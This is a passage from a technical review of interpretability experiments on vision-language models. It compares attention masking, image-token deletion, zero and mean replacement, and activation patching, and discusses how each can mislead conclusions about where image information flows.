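| Image → question | Falls by about 60% in the lowest layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six types |

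From this they inferred that image information enters the question tokens in two stages and moves from there to the last token. They then separated the image patches that overlap objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the other patches caused most of the early drop, while blocking their attention to the object patches caused most of the later one. They interpreted the first stage as forming a general impression of the picture and the second as retrieving relevant details.

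#### How far the two results conflict

The studies' different questions could explain much of their disagreement. Four of Zhang and colleagues' six question types either name the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", or ask for yes or no. For these, the model can compare a word such as "metal" with the image at that word's tokens and settle the answer there, before any information reaches the last token. "What is on the bed?" contains no candidate answers, so the name of the object has to come from the image. Zhang and colleagues also found a slight direct flow of information from the image to the last token for one type with open answers, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?".

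The studies also differ in how many layers they blocked at once. Neo and colleagues saw their largest effect when they blocked all layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues blocked nine at a time, so the model could still read the image directly in the others. Models probably read the image both directly and indirectly, and the balance depends on the task.

#### The early stage may not be about content

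The 60% drop in the lowest layers is the weakest part of the two-stage account. Blocking the image there also disturbs the question tokens' attention. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, Fan and colleagues avoided nearly all the damage from such a block by moving the image's attention weight onto a single patch. The early drop could therefore come largely from disturbed attention instead of a missing impression of the scene. The best check would be to repeat Fan and colleagues' experiment on the 13-billion-parameter version, which Zhang and colleagues mainly used.

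A 60% fall in the probability of the right answer may also leave it as the model's top choice. A probability of 0.9, for example, would fall to 0.36, which could still be higher than the probability of any other answer.

Other models may have no strong early stage. *FlowMM* (2025) found much less attention between image and text in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's shallow layers than in its deeper ones. Attention weights don't measure how much information moves, so this is only a reason not to assume that LLaVA's layer numbers apply to other models.

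### Relay tokens

Parts of the prompt other than the question can also pass information on. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) explain this in an appendix to *Ask Twice, Look Twice* on a similar experiment. To find out why models do worse when the question comes before the image than when it comes after, they blocked the last token in Qwen3-VL-8B from reading either the question or the image in all 36 layers. They then measured accuracy on 250 yes-or-no examples.

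| Last token blocked from | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.8% | 57.6% |
| The question | −5.6 points | +0.4 |
| The image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Random text of the same size | −0.8 | +0.4 |

With the question after the image, blocking the last token from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. According to the appendix, tokens between the question and the answer, such as the full stop and the instruction to answer yes or no, attend to the question in the early layers, and the last token can attend to these relay tokens. The loss of 5.6 points therefore measures only what direct attention to the question adds to the information that the relay tokens already supply.

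Abhinandan and colleagues make this argument about the question, but it applies equally to the image. When the image comes first, every token in the question and after it can pick up image information and pass it on. The 0.0 in the table means that reading the image directly added nothing measurable on these examples. The model could still have used the image through the tokens that follow it.

The other column gives some support for this interpretation. The causal mask prevents a question placed before the image from attending to it, so reordering the prompt removes the question as a relay without any added intervention. In that order, blocking the last token from attending to the image lowered the score by 9.6 points. But reordering also changes other things, including how well the last token can attend to the question. Only a mask on the question tokens in the original order would test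 the route directly.

Extending the mask to the whole span after the question raised the loss from 9.6 to 20.4 points. Some of the increase may come from the relay tokens, but the wider mask seems to have done other damage too. Accuracy fell to about 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and missing information alone should not make a model worse than guessing. The image follows the question in this order, so the mask also covered the image tokens and may have stopped them from attending to one another. Abhinandan and colleagues describe this version as less clean and use it only as supporting evidence.

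The low starting accuracy also limits the other figures. A model that starts at 58.8% can lose only about nine points before it reaches chance, so a small effect is hard to detect.

### Removing the image partway through an answer

Image information can remain in many more places when the answer is long. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested eight models of 2 to 38 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. The models had to explain their reasoning before answering. In one experiment, they deleted all the image entries from the KV cache after the model had generated 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens. In the other, they removed the image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers before generation began. The remaining tokens kept their original positions in both experiments, so re-indexing can't explain the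 results.

The table shows the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, on four benchmarks. WeMath tests visual mathematics, LogicVista tests logical reasoning, MMStar tests a mix of perception and reasoning, and HallusionBench tests resistance to visual illusions and false assumptions.

| Image removed | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3 | 50.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
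| After 50 tokens | 64.6 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| After 100 tokens | 69.9 | 42.9 | 66.3 | 73.6 |
| After 200 tokens | 71.7 | 49.1 | 68.0 | 73.9 |
| From the last 5 layers | 73.1 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| From the last 10 layers | 70.5 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| From the last 15 layers | 52.1 | 26.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |

Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that models depend on the image mainly in the first part of the answer and in the intermediate layers. They find that 200 tokens is generally a good point to drop the image.

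#### Many answers ended before the deletion

The scores for late deletions include answers that had already ended, which the deletion couldn't affect. The paper also reports the average share of the prompt that each deletion removed, counting zero for answers that ended too early or grew longer than the original. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HallusionBench, this share was 53.5% at step 50, 1.3% at step 200 and 0.1% at step 300. The unchanged score at step 200 is therefore very weak evidence about how the model uses images. Comparing only the answers still in progress would be a fairer test.

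The result at step 50 is much better evidence, since the deletion took effect in many answers and the HallusionBench score still didn't fall. On LogicVista, the same deletion lowered the score by 16.5 points, and Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell even further, from 51.6 to 27.9. Some tasks still need access to the image after the first 50 tokens.

The results for video are also mixed. Sammani and Deligiannis say that deletion at step 50 can save most of the cache without lowering accuracy. This was true of the 2- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models on the video benchmark MVBench, but the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.5%.

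#### Where the information remains

After image tokens are deleted at step 50, later tokens can still attend to the cached states of the question and the first 50 answer tokens, which the model computed with the image present. A small loss in performance therefore shows that the model could generate the rest of the answer nearly as well without attending to the image tokens again, but that part of the answer may still have depended on image information in the cached states.

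Removing image tokens from only the last five of 36 layers still lets the text tokens attend to them in the first 31. The small loss in performance fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that attention to the image in late layers adds little.

Text the model has already generated can also preserve image information. If the answer begins with "the right triangle has legs of 3 and 4", the model can calculate the third side from those words. In one of Kaduri and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 answered 73.2% of the MME questions correctly using only InternVL2's written description of each picture, while InternVL2 answered 84.8% correctly with the image. A description alone can therefore supply much of the information needed, although the two scores come from different models.

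Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that earlier hidden states may supply the missing visual information, or that the model may fall back on what its language training makes likely. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. To do that, one could stop at step 50, delete the image, and recompute the states of the question and the partial answer from their words alone. If the model then continued as well as it did with the old states, the words would be enough to produce the rest of the answer. A worse continuation would mean that the old states held image information the words did not express. Generating the entire answer without an image would show how well the model can guess from the question alone.

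## What a replaced token keeps and what it adds

Overwriting image tokens before the language model's first layer removes their original vectors from the sequence, so those vectors can't influence the answer indirectly through other tokens, as they can under a partial mask. Replacement also keeps every token in its position, which avoids the distortions caused by re-indexing. But the new vectors still take a share of attention, and the model has no signal that they are empty, so they may affect the answer as if they were part of the picture.

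### A zero vector in the first two layers

Suppose a researcher overwrites I2 with zeros in the six-token example (S, I1, I2, I3, Q1, Q2). A Llama-type layer begins by dividing each token's state by its root mean square, with a small constant to avoid division by zero, so a zero vector stays zero. From the normalised state $x$, the layer then computes

$$q = W_Q x + b_Q, \qquad k = W_K x + b_K, \qquad v = W_V x + b_V.$$

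Vicuna's projections have no bias terms $b$, so all three vectors are zero. Rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero, so the slot's score is 0 for every later query, at any distance. The slot still receives attention weight, but its zero value vector adds nothing to the attention output.

Some other language models, including the Qwen2.5 family, have key and value biases. In these models, a zeroed slot has the key $b_K$, rotated according to its position, and the value $b_V$, a constant that it passes to every token that attends to it.

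Even without biases, the slot stays empty for only one layer, because I2 also attends to other tokens. Its query is zero, so its scores for S, I1 and itself are all 0, and the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. Every head therefore outputs the plain average

$$o = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(v_S + v_{I1} + 0).$$

The layer adds the result to the slot's state, so the state is no longer zero. Layer 2 normalises that state, which brings even a short vector to roughly the usual scale, and computes an ordinary key and value from it. Q1 can now attend to a blend of S and I1 in the slot that used to hold I2.

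If the researcher zeroes every image token, the image slots can only average values from the system prompt. With $n$ system tokens, the $k$-th image slot receives the sum of those tokens' values divided by $n + k$. These averages all point in the same direction, and normalisation removes most of the difference in length. From layer 2 onwards, the question tokens can therefore attend to hundreds of near-copies of one vector, which contain no image information but still take up attention. To keep the slots empty, the researcher would have to zero their states again before every layer.

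### A mean embedding in the same layers

The usual alternative is the mean $\bar e$ of a large number of image tokens. In layer 1, every replaced slot has the same non-zero value and, apart from the rotation, the same key. A replaced region therefore resembles one generic patch repeated many times, and tokens that attend to it receive what an average patch would supply. After the layer, the slot's state is

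$$h^1 = \bar e + a^1 + f^1,$$

where $a^1$ and $f^1$ are again the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. The slot absorbs context from earlier tokens, as a zeroed slot does, but here the context mixes with $\bar e$. The longer $\bar e$ is compared with the two additions, the longer the slot goes on resembling a generic patch.

Neo and colleagues chose the mean partly to preserve the norm, or length, of the image tokens. They report no measurement of this, and averaging normally shortens vectors. If $N$ tokens all have length $r$, and the average cosine between two different tokens is $c$, their mean has length

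$$\|\bar e\| = r\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{N}} \approx r\sqrt{c} \quad \text{for large } N.$$

The mean of the image tokens has the same norm as a typical token only if all the tokens point in the same direction. If their average cosine similarity is 0.25, the mean has half the norm of a typical token. That may still be much larger than the norm of a word embedding, so the mean could be closer to the normal range than a zero vector is. Multiplying the mean by $r/\|\bar e\|$ restores the norm exactly, but there may be no real patch whose token points in that direction.

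Because of the normalisation, the replacement vector's length hardly affects the first layer's keys and values. It matters afterwards, because information added from the context outweighs a short vector sooner than a long one.

### An object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5

Later studies have largely copied an experiment by Neo and colleagues, who replaced chosen image tokens with mean embeddings and counted how many correct identifications LLaVA-1.5 lost. They used 4,318 filtered COCO photographs, each with fewer than four labelled objects and only one, small example of the target object. In one test, they asked the model to describe the image and checked whether it named the object. In another, they asked whether the object was present. In the third, they asked open questions about 100 hand-picked images.

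| Tokens replaced | Average number | Lost in descriptions | Lost in yes-or-no questions | Lost in open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Unusually high norm | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Highest gradient attribution | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
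| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives a drop of over 70% for object tokens, but that figure also covers adjacent tokens. The object's own tokens account for less than half of the drop.

Replacing forty random tokens with mean vectors did almost no harm, so the large losses in the other rows probably come from missing content rather than from the replacement itself. A solid block of mean vectors might do more harm than scattered ones, though, and this control doesn't test that.

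Neo and colleagues included the high-norm tokens because earlier research had found that some high-norm background patches store information about the whole image. The small loss suggests that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need them to identify a small object. Answering questions about the general scene might depend on them more.

The sample behind these percentages may be much smaller than 4,318. All the LLaVA-1.5 figures for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are multiples of 1/39, or 1/41 for random tokens, so 33.3% could mean 13 images out of 39. The gap between 13 and 28 out of 39 is too large to be due to chance, but two images out of 39 would be weak evidence about high-norm tokens. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, shows the same order in descriptions, with losses of 47.5% for object tokens, 82.9% for object and adjacent tokens together, and 7.6% for high-norm tokens.

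### What the vision encoder leaves in other tokens

The neighbours matter because the vision encoder has already mixed the patches, so they may hold information about the object. Neo and colleagues selected only images in which LLaVA-1.5 failed to identify the object when pixel noise covered it before encoding. When they instead replaced the object's tokens after encoding, the model still mentioned the object in two thirds of its descriptions. The noise may have misled the model in some images, and others may have passed the filter by luck. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that tokens outside the object held a good deal of information about it.

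Deletion and masking would leave the same traces, since they too act on the encoder's output. To remove an object from every token, a researcher has to change the pixels. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* that an object's tokens can also carry information from outside its bounding box, so overwriting them can remove part of the surrounding scene.

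### Replacing tokens in a localisation task

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the experiment from naming objects to drawing boxes around them. They tested both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 8B on 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images, again replacing tokens with the ImageNet mean. Their localisation score averages the success rates at three levels of overlap with the true box (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), so it is stricter than the usual RefCOCO score. For classification, the model had to list all the objects in the picture. The table gives localisation first and classification second.

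| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% / 58.1% | 47.0% / 65.3% | 72.6% / 83.3% |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7% / 55.3% | 43.7% / 65.5% | 72.4% / 81.9% |
| Whole object | 5.9% / 19.4% | 7.4% / 31.4% | 11.3% / 33.2% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 0.7% / 11.3% | 0.6% / 15.1% | 3.8% / 23.7% |
| Random 16% of the image | 33.7% / 56.4% | 43.8% / 63.9% | 70.5% / 83.0% |

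Every token kept its position, so re-indexing can't explain the collapse in localisation. The number of tokens replaced can't explain it either, because the object took up about 8% of the tokens in LLaVA-1.5, and replacing twice as many at random did little damage.

Replacing only the object's interior also did little damage, because the outer ring was enough for nearly the full score. The interior tokens may still have held useful information, but the ring may have held much of it too, partly because the encoder had mixed the patches.

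Results for the adjacent tokens give further evidence of leakage. Schaumlöffel and colleagues counted a token as part of the object if it overlapped the object's outline by even one pixel, so the ring of tokens around the object should have shown only background. Replacing that ring as well still reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's classification score from 19.4% to 11.3%. Some of this drop may come from removing clues in the surroundings. To limit guessing from context, the researchers kept only objects that the models stopped identifying once software had painted them out of the picture. But the intact 7B model listed only 58.1% of these objects, so the filter may be less effective for the listing task.

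#### When the model reads the new vector as content

In another experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues filled the slots around an object with randomly chosen copies of the object's own tokens. The predicted boxes grew with the number of rings added. With one ring of copies, they best matched a box enlarged by one token, and with two rings, a box enlarged by two. Although the copies were in the wrong places, so that an eye might sit below a mouth, the models treated them as part of the object. A replacement can therefore add evidence as well as remove it.

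They conclude from this that the models use an object's tokens to set the limits of the box, largely regardless of how those tokens are arranged. Shuffling the tokens within the object supports this for LLaVA-1.5, where localisation stayed at 35.3% in the 7B version and fell from 47.0% to 45.2% in the 13B version. In InternVL-3.5 it fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement matters a great deal in that model.

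#### Does spatial reasoning need the object's tokens?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, used the same mean replacement to test whether a model has to locate two objects precisely before it can say how they relate. Their 614 photographs came from What's Up, a set of controlled scenes with one object beside, behind or in front of another. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, replacing the tokens of the first object cut its localisation score from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the spatial relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the second object's tokens had a similar effect. LLaVA-1.5 7B showed no loss on relations, but its accuracy was already about chance before the replacement, at 24.8% on questions with four options.

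The Qwen result is good evidence that the model can name the relation without a precise box, but weaker evidence that it can do so without information about where the object is. Traces of the object may remain in neighbouring tokens, and when the researchers also replaced the ring of tokens around the first object, relation accuracy fell to 89.7%.

The replacement may also reveal the object's location. A block of identical vectors in an otherwise normal image keeps the object's position and rough outline, and the question names the missing object. Deleting the tokens would remove that block, although gaps in the position numbers might still reveal the location. A simple test would be to add a second block of mean vectors, with the same shape, on the opposite side of the other object. If the model's accuracy then fell sharply, it had probably been using the original block to locate the object.

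### Zeros, a null vector, shuffled tokens and noise

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared four ways to overwrite the whole image in LLaVA-1.5. Their decoding method runs the model with the real image and with the replacement, and computes for each candidate token $w$

$$\Delta(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{image}) - \log P(w \mid \text{replacement}).$$

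A low $\Delta$ means that the image did little to make the token likely. The method penalises such tokens to reduce hallucination, meaning claims that the image doesn't support. Each replacement was tested on a subset of MMHal-Bench. The benchmark has 96 questions that call for free-form answers, which a GPT model grades. Higher scores are better, and beam search, a standard decoding method, scores 1.49 on the benchmark.

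| Replacement for the image tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.55 |
| A "null" vector learned from 100 images | 3.48 |
| The image's own tokens, shuffled | 3.22 |
| Random noise with the same variance | 3.15 |

Zhao and colleagues take the similar scores of the zeros and the null vector as a sign that zeros aren't uniquely harmful to the model's internal states, but the score can't establish that because it measures the quality of the answers after the penalty. It shows which replacement makes a useful contrast for decoding, not which one best imitates a missing image. A vector that badly disturbed attention might still make a useful contrast. The zeros and the null vector also both fill every slot with one repeated vector, so they could share the same fault.

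With a single automatic judge and so few answers, a difference of 0.07 is also too small to rank the two. The method also makes answers slightly shorter and more cautious, which the judge may reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe $\Delta$ as a diagnostic signal, not a causal measure. In a separate check on 50 images, $\Delta$ separated hallucinated from supported words only slightly better than chance (0.588, where chance is 0.5).

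The lower score for shuffled tokens makes sense because shuffling keeps the image's content. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly listed slightly more of the objects after a full shuffle (62.4%, up from 58.1%), but its localisation score fell to 1.9%. Shuffling therefore tests whether a task needs the layout of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest that shuffled tokens and noise do worse because partial visual information remains, but random noise contains no information about the picture. The model may treat the noise as content, though the scores can't show this either.

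The effect of the zeros also depends on where a researcher inserts them. Zhao and colleagues' formula replaces the vision encoder's output with zeros. In LLaVA-1.5, that output next passes through a projector whose layers have biases, so the zeros would reach the language model as the same non-zero vector in every slot. Only zeros inserted after the projector behave like the zero vector in the worked example.

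### Models that receive the image more than once

Overwriting the input embeddings removes an object's tokens only if the model has no other copy of them. InternVL-3.5 receives each picture twice, as a small overview and as high-resolution tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that replacing the object in the overview alone lowered classification by 9.5 points, and replacing it in the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6. Replacing it in both lowered classification by 50.1 points, so each view can largely make up for the loss of the other. The overview matters more for localisation, which fell by 36.4 points when the object was replaced there and by 9.7 when it was replaced in the tiles.

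Other models add image features again inside the language model. *DeepStack* (2024) introduced a design that feeds different visual tokens into different layers through a residual connection, and Qwen3-VL uses a variant of it. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers.

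If a researcher zeroes only the input embeddings of such a model, the slots pick up some context in layer 1, and then the model adds real image features to them before layer 2. To remove the image by replacement, the researcher must also overwrite the features added later. Full masking removes the image because it hides the slots in every layer, including anything the model adds to them. Deletion also works if the code drops the additions that belong to the deleted slots.

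Du and colleagues measured the difference on 1,838 GQA questions about the attributes of objects. They replaced the input embeddings, the later additions or both, either with zeros or with the mean over 48 images. They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, the original DeepStack model and Granite Vision, a 4-billion-parameter model from IBM.

| Input embeddings | Later additions | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision | DeepStack |
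|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 72.5% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Zeros | Image | 54.5% | 67.6% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| Mean | Image | 50.5% | 65.4% | 69.8% | 29.4% |
| Image | Zeros | 72.2% | 71.9% | 51.6% | 77.9% |
| Zeros | Zeros | 31.6% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Mean | Mean | 43.1% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 10.4% |

Zeroing only the input embeddings lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by about 5 points, while zeroing everything lowered it by almost 30. Someone who zeroed only the input embeddings and assumed this removed the image would wrongly conclude that the model barely needs the image for these questions.

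The later features also seem to work as a backup in Qwen3-VL-8B. When Du and colleagues gave the input and the later features differently coloured versions of the same object in a photograph, the model's answers never followed the later features. But zeroing only the input left accuracy at 54.5%, while zeroing the later features too lowered it to 31.6%.

In the other two models, the choice of replacement vector can reverse the conclusion. With the later features intact, Granite Vision appears to depend heavily on its input embeddings when they are replaced with zeros, but hardly at all when they are replaced with the mean. DeepStack shows the opposite pattern. Du and colleagues don't explain the reversal. In DeepStack, a mean vector may interfere with the later features because it stays in the residual stream alongside them, whereas zeros add nothing to it, but that would not explain the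 Granite Vision result.

Granite Vision scores 1.0% when every image token is replaced with zeros and 42.3% when every one is replaced with a mean vector. Missing information alone can't explain the 1.0%, because mean vectors give the model no more access to the picture than zeros do. The zeros seem to have broken its ability to answer at all. As a result, the image's estimated contribution to the model's score is 72 points when measured with zeros but 31 when measured with mean vectors.

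## Studies that applied two interventions to the same task

Patching copies states from a run on another image, so it doesn't need an artificial filler such as zeros or a mean vector. Several groups have applied both attention masking and either patching or replacement to the same model and task, and the two interventions sometimes support opposite conclusions.

### How patching measures influence

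In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied how image information reaches the last token of the prompt. They ran a model on two inputs with the same question but different images and different correct answers. For example, the question might be "What is the shape of the object in the image?", with a circle in one image and a square in the other.

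Let $x$ be the original input and $\tilde x$ the counterfactual one, with answers $y$ and $\tilde y$. At layer $\ell$ of the original run, the researchers overwrote the states of a group of tokens $G$ with the states of the same tokens from the counterfactual run:

$$h'_\ell(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_\ell(\tilde x_k) & \text{if token } k \text{ is in } G, \\ h_\ell(x_k) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

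The group was either all the image tokens, all the question tokens or the last token alone. The remaining layers then ran as usual. If the patched states determine the answer, it should change from $y$ to $\tilde y$. The restoration score measures how far it moves. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be the probability of $\tilde y$ in the original run, $p_{\text{patch}}$ its probability after patching and $p_{\text{cf}}$ its probability in the counterfactual run. Then

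$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{cf}} - p_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Suppose the model gives "square" a probability of 0.02 for the circle image and 0.92 for the square image. If patching raises the probability for the circle image to 0.47, the score is (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02), or 0.5. Salazar and colleagues used only pairs in which the model answered both inputs correctly, and they clipped scores to between 0 and 1.

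The main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered three kinds of question in one word. Recognition questions ask what an object is. Relation questions ask where one object is relative to another. Localization questions ask where an object is in the image, and the model answers with a word such as "left" instead of drawing a box. Each task had 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes and a set of photographs.

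### Recognition survives a block on the image

In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues patched the question tokens in every layer. The last token could then get information about the original image from the image tokens and about the counterfactual image from the question tokens, so the answer showed which source had more influence. In another experiment, they masked one set of links at a time in every layer, without patching anything. The table compares the two experiments and gives the masking results as percentage-point changes in accuracy.

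| Task | Answers that follow the image tokens after patching | Image → last token blocked | Image → question blocked | Question → last token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, synthetic | 2.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localization, synthetic | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 96.7% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, photographs | 8.6% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
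| Localization, photographs | 10.1% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

On photographs, 59 of the 61 patched recognition answers followed the image tokens, but masking the last token's attention to those tokens did not lower accuracy. Someone who ran only the masking experiment might have concluded that the last token doesn't use the image tokens for recognition.

The two interventions agree better on relations. After patching, 91.4% of the answers on photographs followed the question tokens, and blocking those tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 50.2%. The model scored only 26.4% with a black image, so a lot of image information must have reached the answer by other routes.

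Blocking the last token from attending to the question tokens lowered the score on the same task by only 1.5 points, even though patching suggests that those tokens determine the answer. Salazar and colleagues point out that the last token could still attend to special tokens, such as the markers between the question and the answer. Like the relay tokens in earlier masking studies, these could have passed the information on.

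Some of the differences between the columns could come from differences in the samples. For spatial relations in photographs, the patching experiment used 959 pairs, each made by flipping an image horizontally, so it tested only "left" and "right". The masking experiment used 1,846 examples, which also included relations such as "above" and "behind". For recognition, patching used 61 pairs and masking used 146 examples, so a change of 1.4 points under masking is a difference of two answers.

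### The question tokens can be enough on their own

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the question tokens held enough information for recognition. They gave the model an image of random noise but replaced the question tokens' states in every layer with those from a run on the real image, so only the question tokens held information about the real image.

Of the recognition questions about photographs that the model had answered correctly with the real image, it still answered 81.9% correctly with noise. The figures were 94.9% for relations, 95.8% for localization and 100% for each of the three synthetic tasks. With a black image instead of noise, recognition rose to 91.7%, so the noise itself probably caused some of the errors.

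The same question states therefore supported the right answer when the image tokens contained noise, but hardly affected the answer when those tokens showed a different object. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally reads an object's identity directly from the image tokens, but can use the question tokens instead if something disrupts this process.

The study distinguishes what a model can do from what it normally does. Masking tests whether the model can answer without a given route. Patching with a counterfactual image tests which route it normally uses, and patching into a noise image tests whether the question route is sufficient. According to the study, researchers need all three tests because a model may switch to a backup route when one is blocked, which can hide the route it normally uses.

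#### Does the model have to switch routes?

The distinction is useful, but the results do not prove that the last token switches between the two sources. It may always combine both, with the image tokens contributing more.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and we measure the evidence for the original answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's. Let the image tokens contribute 7 to the log-odds and the question tokens 3. Tokens from a counterfactual image contribute the same amount as the tokens they replace, but with the opposite sign.

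| Condition | Log-odds | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7 + 3 = 10 | 99.995% |
| Question tokens patched | 7 − 3 = 4 | 98.2% |
| Last token blocked from the image | 0 + 3 = 3 | 95.3% |
| Noise image, original question states | 0 + 3 = 3 | 95.3% |

This sum reproduces the main recognition results. The answer matches the image tokens after patching and doesn't change under the block or the noise, though the question tokens contribute 3 in every row where they hold the original states. The restoration score for patching the question tokens is about 0.02, even though they supply 30% of the evidence. When the model is very confident, tokens can therefore make a real contribution and still have a score near zero.

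Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities would help separate the two explanations. If the question tokens contribute more after the block than before it, the model does rely on them more. Some of that increase could be automatic, though, because blocking the image tokens raises the last token's attention weights on the other tokens.

Patching also creates an unusual state in which the question tokens carry information from one image and the image tokens represent another. The result shows which source has more influence on the answer when the two conflict. In ordinary use they agree, and the model may use both.

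Another possible explanation is that the special tokens relay image content to the last token. Salazar and colleagues never patched the special tokens, so in the patched runs these could still pass on content from the original image. They could also do so when the last token was blocked from the image. If recognition normally relied on this relay, it would appear to depend on the image tokens under patching, while masking would show no loss, as in the table. However, patching the image tokens still changed recognition answers in late layers, when few layers remained for a two-step route, which limits this possibility. Patching the special tokens together with the question tokens would test it directly.

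#### Prompts, scores and models

Listing the possible answers in the prompt changed which tokens mattered. When the recognition question ended with an instruction to choose from named options, patching the question tokens in the middle layers changed many answers to the counterfactual object. When the question was open, the same patching had no effect in any layer. Paraphrasing the question without listing options did not change which tokens mattered most. These results support the idea that masking studies disagreed partly because some of their questions named the possible answers.

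Another apparent contradiction came from scoring the same intervention on the same images in two ways. On synthetic localization with a noise image, patching the question tokens gave an accuracy of 100% but a restoration score of 0.08. The model's most probable word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. Accuracy compared only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", and the correct one always ranked highest of those four. The restoration score used the probability over the whole vocabulary.

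The patching and masking results conflict more seriously in LLaVA-1.5 7B. Salazar and colleagues report that patching shows the same routes for recognition as in Qwen3-VL-4B, with no sign that the question tokens matter. But blocking the question tokens from the image cut LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic recognition from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. Blocking the last token from the image lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

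The model, task and images are the same here, so the disagreement must come from the interventions or their scores. One possible cause is disturbed attention in the early layers. Fan and colleagues largely avoided this by moving the blocked attention weight onto a single patch. If doing the same restored recognition here, the 75.5-point loss would be weak evidence of where the model reads the object's identity.

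### A backup that appears after an ablation

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that the same patch can have opposite effects before and after another intervention. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another.

One experiment swapped position information between the two outer squares while keeping their colours in place. It overwrote the left square's tokens with those of a right-hand square of the same colour from another image, and the right square's tokens with those of a left-hand square chosen the same way. Across 100 pairs of images, overwriting only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. Overwriting the strips of background around the squares as well changed it reliably at every layer up to about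 layer 24. The vision encoder had evidently spread information about the layout into the background.

Cui and colleagues then removed this layout information by replacing each square's embeddings with those of the same square shown alone in the centre of an image, and the background embeddings with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Patching only the squares now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20.

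The task, model and score stayed the same, so the ablation must have made the squares' own tokens decisive. The language model apparently rebuilt the order of the squares, perhaps from their position indices, which the ablation left unchanged. This mechanism may also operate in the intact model, where the encoder's stronger signal would hide its effect. Cui and colleagues could measure it only on images the model still answered correctly, so the results may not apply to images it answered incorrectly after the ablation.

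### Blocking and swapping the image during an answer

Salazar and colleagues studied one-word answers. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with longer ones. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, how many objects of a given colour an image contained.

When the model had to answer immediately, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the image did not lower the score, provided that the question tokens had attended to the image. When the model reasoned step by step first, the same block lowered the score by 24 or 28 points on one set of images, depending on the batch settings. The same difference appeared on a set of ordinary photographs. The finding that the last token doesn't need access to the image therefore applies to short answers and shouldn't be extended to long ones.

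Osaka and colleagues tested whether the instruction to reason caused the loss by keeping the instruction but forcing the model to open with its answer. The loss disappeared, so it comes from generating the longer text, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning in that text from the effect of its length.

#### Before and after the colours appear

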